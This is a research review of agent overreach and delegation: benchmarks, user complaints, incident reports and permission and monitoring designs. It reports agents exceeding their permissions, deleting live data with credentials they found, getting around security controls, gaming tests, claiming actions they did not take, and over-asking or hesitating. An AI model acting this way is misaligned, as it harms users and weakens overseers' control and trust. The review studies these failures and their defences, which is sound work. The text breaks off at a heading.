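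The tasks run in a simulated environment where the agent can take the unauthorised action but never needs it to finish. Every task includes some pressure to overstep. The instruction may be vague, the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut, or a colleague with no authority may say the action is fine. In 118 tasks, the pressure is a malicious message planted by an outsider. A simulated user replies if the agent contacts them, and refuses anything out of scope.

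The group tested four models at two effort levels in three harnesses (the software around the model), for a total of 24 set-ups and 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The table averages each model's results over its six set-ups.

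| Model | Finished the task | Overreached | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 30.0% |

Three of the models finished about 95% of the tasks, but GLM 5.3 overreached about 1.5 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Completion rate did not correlate with overreach rate across the 24 set-ups, although four models are too few to rule out a general link between skill and overreach.

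More reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce overreach. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Higher effort reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% but increased it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%. The harness also affected the rate for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Ordinary pressures caused more overreach than attacks did. In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overreached 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressure and 17.6% when an outsider had planted malicious instructions. This fits the incidents above, none of which involved an attacker. Agents were also not reliably more careful when an unauthorised action would do direct harm. They took such actions 17.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for unauthorised actions that wouldn't do direct harm, a difference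 that could be due to chance.

#### The effect of asking first

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. After adjustment for the model, harness, effort level and type of task, asking was associated with 40% lower odds of overreach.

The agent contacted the user in 313 of the overreaching runs, but in 214 of those it did so only after overreaching. Excluding those 214, the agent asked while still within its limits in 2,034 runs and went on to overreach in 99 of them, or about 5%. This figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that overreaches at the first opportunity never gets the chance to ask first. The true rate of overreach after a timely question is probably between 5% and 14%.

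Even then, asking may not be the reason agents stayed within their limits. Zhang and colleagues didn't control which agents asked, so more cautious agents may have both asked more and overreached less. Unlike the simulated user, real people also forget what they authorised, get tired and approve bad requests, so the benefit could be much smaller with them.

#### Why 19.2% isn't an everyday rate

The one-in-five figure is closer to the chance that an agent oversteps when something pushes it to than to the chance that it oversteps in an ordinary user's task. Every task in the benchmark comes from a known failure or a variation on one, and many everyday jobs involve no comparable pressure. Even as an estimate of overreach under pressure, the figure could be too low, because the judges counted only the actions listed for each task and would have missed any other kind of overreach. Runs were also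 limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so a failure like Yue's, which appeared only after the conversation had grown very long, might never have come up.

In repeated runs, overreach was concentrated in particular tasks. The group ran 30 of the tasks three times in every set-up, and the agent overreached at least once in 24% of the combinations of task and set-up. If it had overreached at random in 19% of runs, it would have done so at least once in about 47% of them. So an agent that stays within its limits on a task will probably do so again on the same task. A trial run is useful evidence if the real job closely resembles it, but a much bigger inbox can make the job a different task.

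### What users complain about

Deleted databases are a small part of what users report. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent handled delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. They found 4,367 such posts containing 6,623 reports of failure, and sorted the reports into 23 categories and seven groups, a taxonomy they call MANDATE.

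| Group | Reports | Share | Most common complaint in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Ran on without making progress (1,017) |
| Following instructions and plans | 1,778 | 26.8% | Ignored an explicit instruction (863) |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Reported actions it hadn't taken (679) |
| Limits of autonomy | 1,037 | 15.7% | Did work outside the task (498) |
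| Social norms | 449 | 6.8% | Sounded more certain than it should (237) |
| Exposure of information | 163 | 2.5% | Revealed private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 127 | 1.9% | Passed a test without doing the job |

The most common complaint is wasted time and money, which doesn't require broad permissions. In 276 reports (4.2%), agents took a consequential action without asking, as in the cases above. In another 88, agents got around a security control. The autonomy group also includes 81 complaints about agents that asked when they should have carried on.

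These figures count what people chose to post on Reddit, and they are a poor guide to what users experience. Mittal and colleagues showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users, and the share who had encountered each failure did not correlate with how often it appeared on Reddit. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had seen it. Five of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, and one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. These shares are rough because few people were asked about each failure, and people can only report what they noticed.

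Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than other participants did, and said they were more willing to keep delegating. Failures may seem less frightening once people have dealt with one. However, the study recruited frequent users, so it probably missed people who had given up on agents after a serious failure.

The most common remedy participants proposed, at 36%, was changing their instructions to the agent. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to favour better instructions or more checking. This is worrying because clear instructions didn't prevent the deletions in the Replit and Yue cases.

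### What the incidents cannot show

Nobody counts the sessions in which an agent had access to a live database and nothing went wrong. Ten published disasters would be alarming if they came from 1,000 sessions with that access, but reassuring if they came from 10 million. Without this count, it is also hard to tell whether confidence in a model contributed to these incidents. If nine out of ten developers who give agents access to live systems use a top model, nine out of ten incidents would involve a top model even if its reputation had made nobody less careful.

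The published cases are also unusual. An agent that deletes a company's data and then writes an apology is newsworthy, while a developer who loses an afternoon's work and restores it from a backup has little reason to report it. Some reports are impossible to check. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the post had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it.

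First accounts can also overstate the damage. When Crane published his, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and he was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered all the data. Lemkin and Grigorev also got their data back. The lasting damage in these cases was mostly limited to lost working time, partly because of luck and help from large companies.

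The agent's error was only one of several causes in most of the incidents. Replit's agent would have deleted only test data if it had been working in a separate test database, and a 48-hour delay on deletions would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo. In both cases, a buggy script or a tired employee with the same access could have done similar damage. But an agent can make such an accident more likely because it may search the machine for a credential its user had forgotten, as the PocketOS agent did.

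## Does better information about competence improve delegation?

Information about an AI's reliability helps people reject some of its wrong answers. But some ways of providing this information also lead people to reject right answers, and others don't change how much people delegate. Most tests so far concern advice, where a person reads an answer and decides whether to use it. None measured which permissions people grant an agent.

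### A traffic light beside the advice

In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

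Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, which used an older version of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over cases with right and wrong advice, and very different patterns could produce it. The signals may have changed nothing when the advice was right and added about 15 points when it was wrong. Or they may have added 20 points when the advice was wrong and taken away about 5 when it was right, because a doubtful rating discouraged physicians from following good advice. In a hospital where nine recommendations in ten were right, the first pattern would raise average scores by about 1.5 points and the second would lower them by about 2.3.

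The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating together, so the overall gain doesn't show what either would do alone. The benchmark figure is a capability claim, and launch pages show it without the rating. If the rating produced the entire gain, publishing benchmark scores more prominently would not improve delegation.

The rating is in effect a second opinion from three other models. It should work well for planted errors, which other models are unlikely to make. It may work less well for mistakes that models make on their own, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The light would then stay green despite the error, and the physician would get no warning.

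### Hedged answers

An easier way to convey doubt is to have the AI express it in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the internet.

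| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Personal-hedge group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Personal-hedge group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal-hedge group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal-hedge group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

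Within the first hedge group, a personal hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 points when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy more on wrong answers (15 points) but lowered it much more on right ones (12 points). These exploratory estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. In the main analysis, personal hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant.

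Much of the over-reliance remained when the AI hedged. Even after reading that it was unsure, people did worse on its wrong answers than people who had no AI. The AI was wrong 50% of the time, which makes hedging look more useful than it would be with a current model. If an AI is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, a 3-point loss on its right answers would outweigh an 8-point gain on its wrong ones.

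The hedges in this experiment appeared at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so they didn't indicate whether any particular answer was right. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong would do better, and users might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

Companies have a reason to avoid personal hedges, even though that wording worked best. People in the personal-hedge group were less willing to use the system in future than people whose AI never hedged (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). One complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers".

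### Explanations and sources

Explanations seem like an obvious remedy, since users can check them for mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI that Chen and colleagues also used. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

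| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that clearly helped in both cases, increasing agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and reducing it by 10 when Theta was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction. In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

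Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Those who clicked were right 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% when people had sources but didn't click on them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and sources that seem to support a wrong answer can do harm, as they probably did in the dermatology study.

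The format of an explanation can have an even larger effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when the model gave its standard output, and in 30% when it reasoned step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Physicians may have taken the list as a sign that the model had been thorough rather than as a sign of doubt.

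This evidence counts against relying on a written rationale beside each of an agent's approval prompts. If an agent explains why a folder should be deleted, users will probably approve the deletion more often, whether or not it is the right decision. A link to the folder's contents is closer to a source, but it helps only users who open it.

### Confidence signals that mislead

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of miscalibrated signals. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. In eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven, it did the reverse. In the other five, it expressed medium confidence.

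Accuracy rose by 20 points after advice with calibrated signals, but by only 2 points after advice with reversed ones. On the study's odds-based measures, people's tendency to follow wrong advice was about three times as high with reversed signals as with calibrated ones (0.46 against 0.14), and their tendency to reject right advice was almost twelve times as high (6.29 against 0.54).

Each puzzle came with the same signal for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of this. Signals in a real product would also rarely be reversed so often. Fregosi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making an AI seem more confident than it should be improved people's results, presumably because they had been giving its advice too little weight. Inflated confidence can help people who rely too little on a good system, but it would hurt those who already trust the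 system too much.

Users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. They rated advice as considerably more useful when the AI expressed high rather than low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified affected their ratings much less (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its signals to please users would therefore make its AI sound certain.

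Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve this. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models on diagnostic questions that included misleading hints. When a hint seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A coding agent could be similarly misled by a file comment that wrongly described a database as a test copy.

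### Publishing an accuracy figure

In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system, an early kind of advice program, improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues, who recount that study, also describe a 2008 experiment on a device for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who didn't. Accurate information about reliability can therefore raise reliance, lower it or leave it unchanged.

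What people expect before they see the figure may partly explain these differences. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Each group had about 90 people, and half of the groups learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

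| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in score, hidden | Change in score, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Showing the figure significantly reduced reliance on the two weaker advisors and made no significant difference to reliance on the best one. It also prevented the loss people suffered from trusting the worst advisor without knowing its record. Disclosure should have these effects, but the study compared good and bad advisors, so it doesn't show whether people became better at spotting individual wrong guesses.

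Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the pattern to users' expectations. People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected about 60% on average, whichever advisor they had. The disclosed accuracy was therefore lower than expected for the weaker advisors and about as expected for the best one.

Expert-level claims could change this result by raising expectations. If a launch page had led people to expect 95% accuracy, learning that the true figure was 60% would also have disappointed them. Some might then have rejected an advisor much better than they were. Participants in the 60% groups were right only 37% of the time on their own but thought they were right about 60% of the time, and disclosing the AI's accuracy does not correct that overestimate.

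### Choosing between ten systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which buyers can't easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

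Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, because their training data had flaws that the score didn't reflect. The chance that a high-scoring system was good therefore depended on how many of the ten systems were bad. Seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good when three of the ten were bad, compared with one of four when nine were bad.

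| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a high scorer is good | Expected accuracy of a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 34% |

Using the scores to avoid bad systems helped people make about 1.2 more correct decisions in ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the scores didn't reliably help. Benchmark scores could become similarly unhelpful if companies learned to raise them without improving their agents. A buyer who saw a 95% score would then have less reason to think the agent was good.

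The scores had no measurable effect on how *often* people delegated. With nine bad systems, participants in the two groups without full information still delegated about a third of their decisions. Every decision had two options, so even a high scorer would have done worse than a coin toss in that condition. This suggests that a published score may have more effect on which company's agent people use than on how much they let any agent do.

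Another group faced nine bad systems and one good one, but had enough information to identify the good one with certainty. This information nearly eliminated over-reliance on bad systems, but people still delegated only 58% of their decisions to the good one, which was right 90% of the time. This underuse cost them about 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain it.

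### Demonstrations and practice

Launch demonstrations usually show an agent succeeding, but a user would learn more about when to trust it from a task where it might do badly. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using an agent that moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves over five rounds. After each round, the software offered an updated agent, which could be better or worse.

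Some participants watched both agents play the board they had just corrected. Others watched them on a random board or one chosen to maximise the difference between their scores, and some didn't watch them at all. The researchers analysed results from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent did better on average across 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the chosen board recognised this 73% of the time, compared with 42% of the time for people who saw the familiar board. People who saw the chosen board were also slightly better at judging good updates. The familiar board, however, made it easier to see whether an update had helped on that board.

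Participants then chose whether to play a final game for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. Those who had seen the most revealing boards delegated most often, though the difference was clear only in comparison with the group that saw random boards. The group that saw the most revealing boards was also the only one in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who didn't. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that better information can match delegation to competence, but a mistake in the game cost participants only a little money.

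People didn't recognise how useful the revealing demonstrations were. They were about as satisfied with these demonstrations as with the familiar board, and thought the familiar board showed more clearly what their corrections had changed. Companies that choose demonstrations based on what users say they like would have no reason to pick the more revealing kind.

The method is hard to apply to real agents. The researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew every agent's score on every board, and nobody has such scores for an agent that answers email. A company could still show users the tasks on which a new model behaves most differently from the old one, including those where it does worse.

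Training seems to work better when it includes practice with feedback than when it consists only of instruction. Bad advice still misled physicians in the earlier trial after a 20-hour course, and nearly all the drivers in the Cadillac study knew they were supposed to watch the road. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed, though that improvement may not last.

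### What a disclosure for agents would contain

Participants in the lie-detection study received an unusually good disclosure, because the figure described the AI's accuracy on the exact transcripts in front of them. A benchmark score on a launch page describes performance on tasks other than the user's own. To help people decide what to let an agent do, a disclosure would need at least three measurements that a general score leaves out.

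A reliability figure should come from work that resembles the user's, done with the same tools and settings, and should include the number of attempts. If an agent completes *n* jobs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 30 jobs without a failure, the true rate could still be one in ten. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 jobs without a failure, and few users could run that many tests themselves.

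An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails only on particular kinds of jobs or at random on all of them. A successful trial run justifies giving the agent more authority if its failures are predictable, so the disclosure should include how often repeated runs of the same job gave the same result.

GLM 5.3 overreached much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but a label that showed only completed tasks would make them look equally safe. A label that included the rate of overreach would also have to specify whether the tasks involved pressure to overstep.

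A short disclosure could cover all three. In an invented example, an email agent's label shows that the agent sorted 380 of 400 test inboxes correctly, got the same result in 19 of 20 repeated runs, and deleted or sent something without permission in 6 of the 400. A user could reasonably conclude from these figures, but not from an intelligence ranking, that the agent is good enough to suggest changes but shouldn't delete anything unasked.

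Companies would have an incentive to choose test inboxes on which their agents do well. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that public hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, but that public ratings also led some healthcare providers to be selective about which patients they treated. Independent testing would reduce this problem, though no tester can cover every user's work.

### Legal limits on claims

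Regulators can also restrict capability claims themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's order, finalised in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibits the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

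The order binds only DoNotPay, and it allows expert-level claims backed by good evidence. If regulators applied the same standard to AI models generally, the physics results for GPT-6 Astra could support a claim about well-defined calculations, but not a claim that a model is an expert "in anything".

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading drivers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars still needed a driver's constant attention. An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026, the DMV announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California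 marketing and would avoid the suspension.

Neither agency appears to have measured whether its action changed what users do. The surveys and road tests of driver-assistance names suggest that a more modest name could help, but existing owners have already formed habits under the old one. DoNotPay's subscribers would have been easier to study because they received a direct notice. A survey could have measured how many of them later checked the company's documents with a lawyer.

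## Can permission design limit the harm when trust is misplaced?

Permission design can limit the harm, most reliably when nobody has to judge an action correctly as it happens. A folder that an agent can't write to stays safe however capable its user thinks the agent is. Designs that rely on judgment by the user, the agent or a second AI system have had mixed results.

The most reliable measures reduce the loss from each mistake without trying to correct the user's belief about the agent. Suppose a user believes an agent is 99.9% reliable when it is really 95% reliable, and each mistake costs $1,000. The user expects to lose an average of $1 per action but actually loses $50. If a backup reduces the loss from each mistake to $10 worth of time spent restoring files, the average loss falls to 50 cents per action, even though the user still overestimates the agent.

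### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Claude Code applies this idea to files. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, and users can also run its commands in a sandbox isolated from other files and the network.

Strict least privilege would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because an agent working on a test copy didn't need a token that could delete live data. But somebody has to know which credentials are on a machine and what they allow, and Crane didn't know how much power that token had. Least privilege also helps less when the job requires a dangerous power. Yue's agent had to be able to remove emails to carry out the suggestions she accepted. A narrower permission, to move emails to a trash folder but not to empty it,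 would have made its mistake easy to reverse.

Separating test systems from production systems would have protected the live data in the Replit and Opus 5 cases. It didn't protect PocketOS, whose agent used the stored token to get out of the test environment, so separation works only if nothing in the test environment gives access to the live one.

Many users instead write their limits into an instructions file that the agent reads at the start of a session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measured what share of the security rules in such files Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. An automated count gave 16.6%, and human labelling suggested that the true share was lower. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. Most written rules therefore work only if the model obeys them. Limits that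 can be set as deny rules are much stronger. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

### Making mistakes reversible

Backups and delayed deletion help with mistakes that nobody prevented, provided that the agent's own credentials can't delete the backup too.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, an approval system that can undo an agent's commands. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

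Running the command first helps because its text often doesn't reveal what it will do. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, and in one of the group's examples, the deleted files included the source code and its history. Someone who read only the command would have no reason to refuse it.

The group tested Caper on 682 coding tasks where a legitimate request causes harm if carried out carelessly, and on 102 tasks where a command runs a tool with a hidden destructive effect. The last column covers harmless copies of the hidden-effect tasks.

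| Who reviewed the command | Harm, careless execution | Harm, hidden effects | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, before it ran | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The agent itself, after it ran | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

YoloFS, in the third row, shows the agent its own changes and lets it undo them, but this didn't help when the agent didn't recognise the problem. On the hidden-effect tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

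Rollback also can't recall anything that has left the machine, such as an email or a password sent to another server. It would do little to limit the harm from an agent whose main job is to send messages.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so its figures don't measure the product customers use. They also built the hidden-effect benchmark themselves, and it tests exactly what Caper was designed to catch. Even so, making a reviewer stricter can't supply the information it lacks when it reads only the command.

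### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules appear to solve the problem of tired users, because users could decide what an agent may never do before they get tired. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Of the assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day, 11 were required by the stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

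One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model decided beforehand which actions could go ahead and which needed the participant's approval. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

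| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than participants who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No group blocked overreach by obstructing the job, since 94% of required actions went through when participants approved each one and 97% with automated review, and completion was also high with user-written rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts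 but did not reliably save time over a single day.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision, and later approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every private-information action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for these actions, although they couldn't have known in advance that all of them would be overreach.

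It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the people most opposed to an action may have blocked it in advance. That can't explain the whole difference, because even when the actions blocked by rules are included in the total, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. People may feel that a request has already been vetted if it gets through rules they wrote, but the study didn't test this.

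Participants may also have wanted some of the overreach they approved. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but is something many travellers would appreciate. A user who sees a $12 insurance offer and accepts it has arguably authorised it. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake. Of the 35 rule-writers, 19 joined in a later recruitment round that assigned everyone to that group, though the gap was slightly larger without them.

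People in all three groups reported similarly high control over the assistant, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

### Approving consequences instead of steps

Several permitted steps can add up to a result the user has forbidden. Suppose someone tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the detailed invoices into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request suggests a problem. The user would have to remember the restriction and know how the agent made the file to spot it.

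Approving a plan in advance partly addresses this, and users already scrutinise plans more than individual commands, rejecting 39% of plans. But an agent can depart from an approved plan. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried summarising the consequences just before the final action. Their interface shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect, in this case that the attachment came from detailed invoice rows. It links each statement to the recorded events behind it and doesn't label the effect a violation.

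The group had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, with 20 people per interface. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

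Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary and the log contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 8 points in the summary's favour (95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse). The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either interface.

Even the better prompt would be slow to review if it were used for every request. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them unsafe, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Short descriptions would take about four and a half hours to review and give a 45% chance of catching the unsafe request. Consequence summaries would raise that chance to 76%, but they would take more than nine hours, and the user would refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of 83. In practice, people who almost never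 saw an unsafe request would probably stop reading the prompts. Consequence summaries make most sense for the few requests where a mistake would be serious.

The system can also use the records behind the summary to block actions without a person's involvement. This reduced unsafe results from 52 of 120 runs to 6 with one small AI model and from 58 to 7 with another, though each model completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. Blocking works this well only when the records are complete. When some were missing and the system blocked anything uncertain, only 77% of legitimate runs finished. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong summary would become "a new point of trust", and they didn't test whether people would notice that a summary was wrong.

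### Agents that ask at the right time

An agent would need far fewer permission prompts if it asked only when its user wanted to be asked. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. Each gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, the agent can reasonably move a generated image to the trash, but it may need to ask before deleting the image permanently. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in only one such detail.

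Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently. The models often went ahead where most of the students would have stopped, from 20% of those cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. They also stopped in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have gone ahead.

Needless questions interrupt users and can also lead them to approve actions they should check. On the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 36.5% of the cases where it should have stopped and hesitated in 20% of the cases where it should have acted. Suppose an agent with those rates takes 100 actions, of which 5 need a check. It would stop for about 3 of the 5 and for 19 of the other 95, so roughly six in seven of its questions would be unnecessary. Users would learn to say yes, including to the 3 questions that mattered. Everyday actions are probably easier to classify than the benchmark's,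 which would reduce false alarms, but most questions could still be unnecessary when few actions need a check.

Agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgment. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a crude rule, after seeing the scenarios, that checked for words suggesting risk or missing information. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly did not detect the features that mattered.

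Models also asked less often when they did the work themselves. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged a proposed action, it chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time. When it had to complete the same tasks with simulated tools, it ended only 4.2% of them with a question. All ten models showed a drop, although the two tests differed in several ways, and the second never mentioned permission. A company that tests its agent by asking what it would do could therefore overestimate how often the agent will check with users.

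Clear rules made a large difference. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. This result is encouraging for users who can say exactly what they want, but the test cases were short. Yue's instruction was also clear, but the agent lost it from its working memory during a long session.

### A second AI as the reviewer

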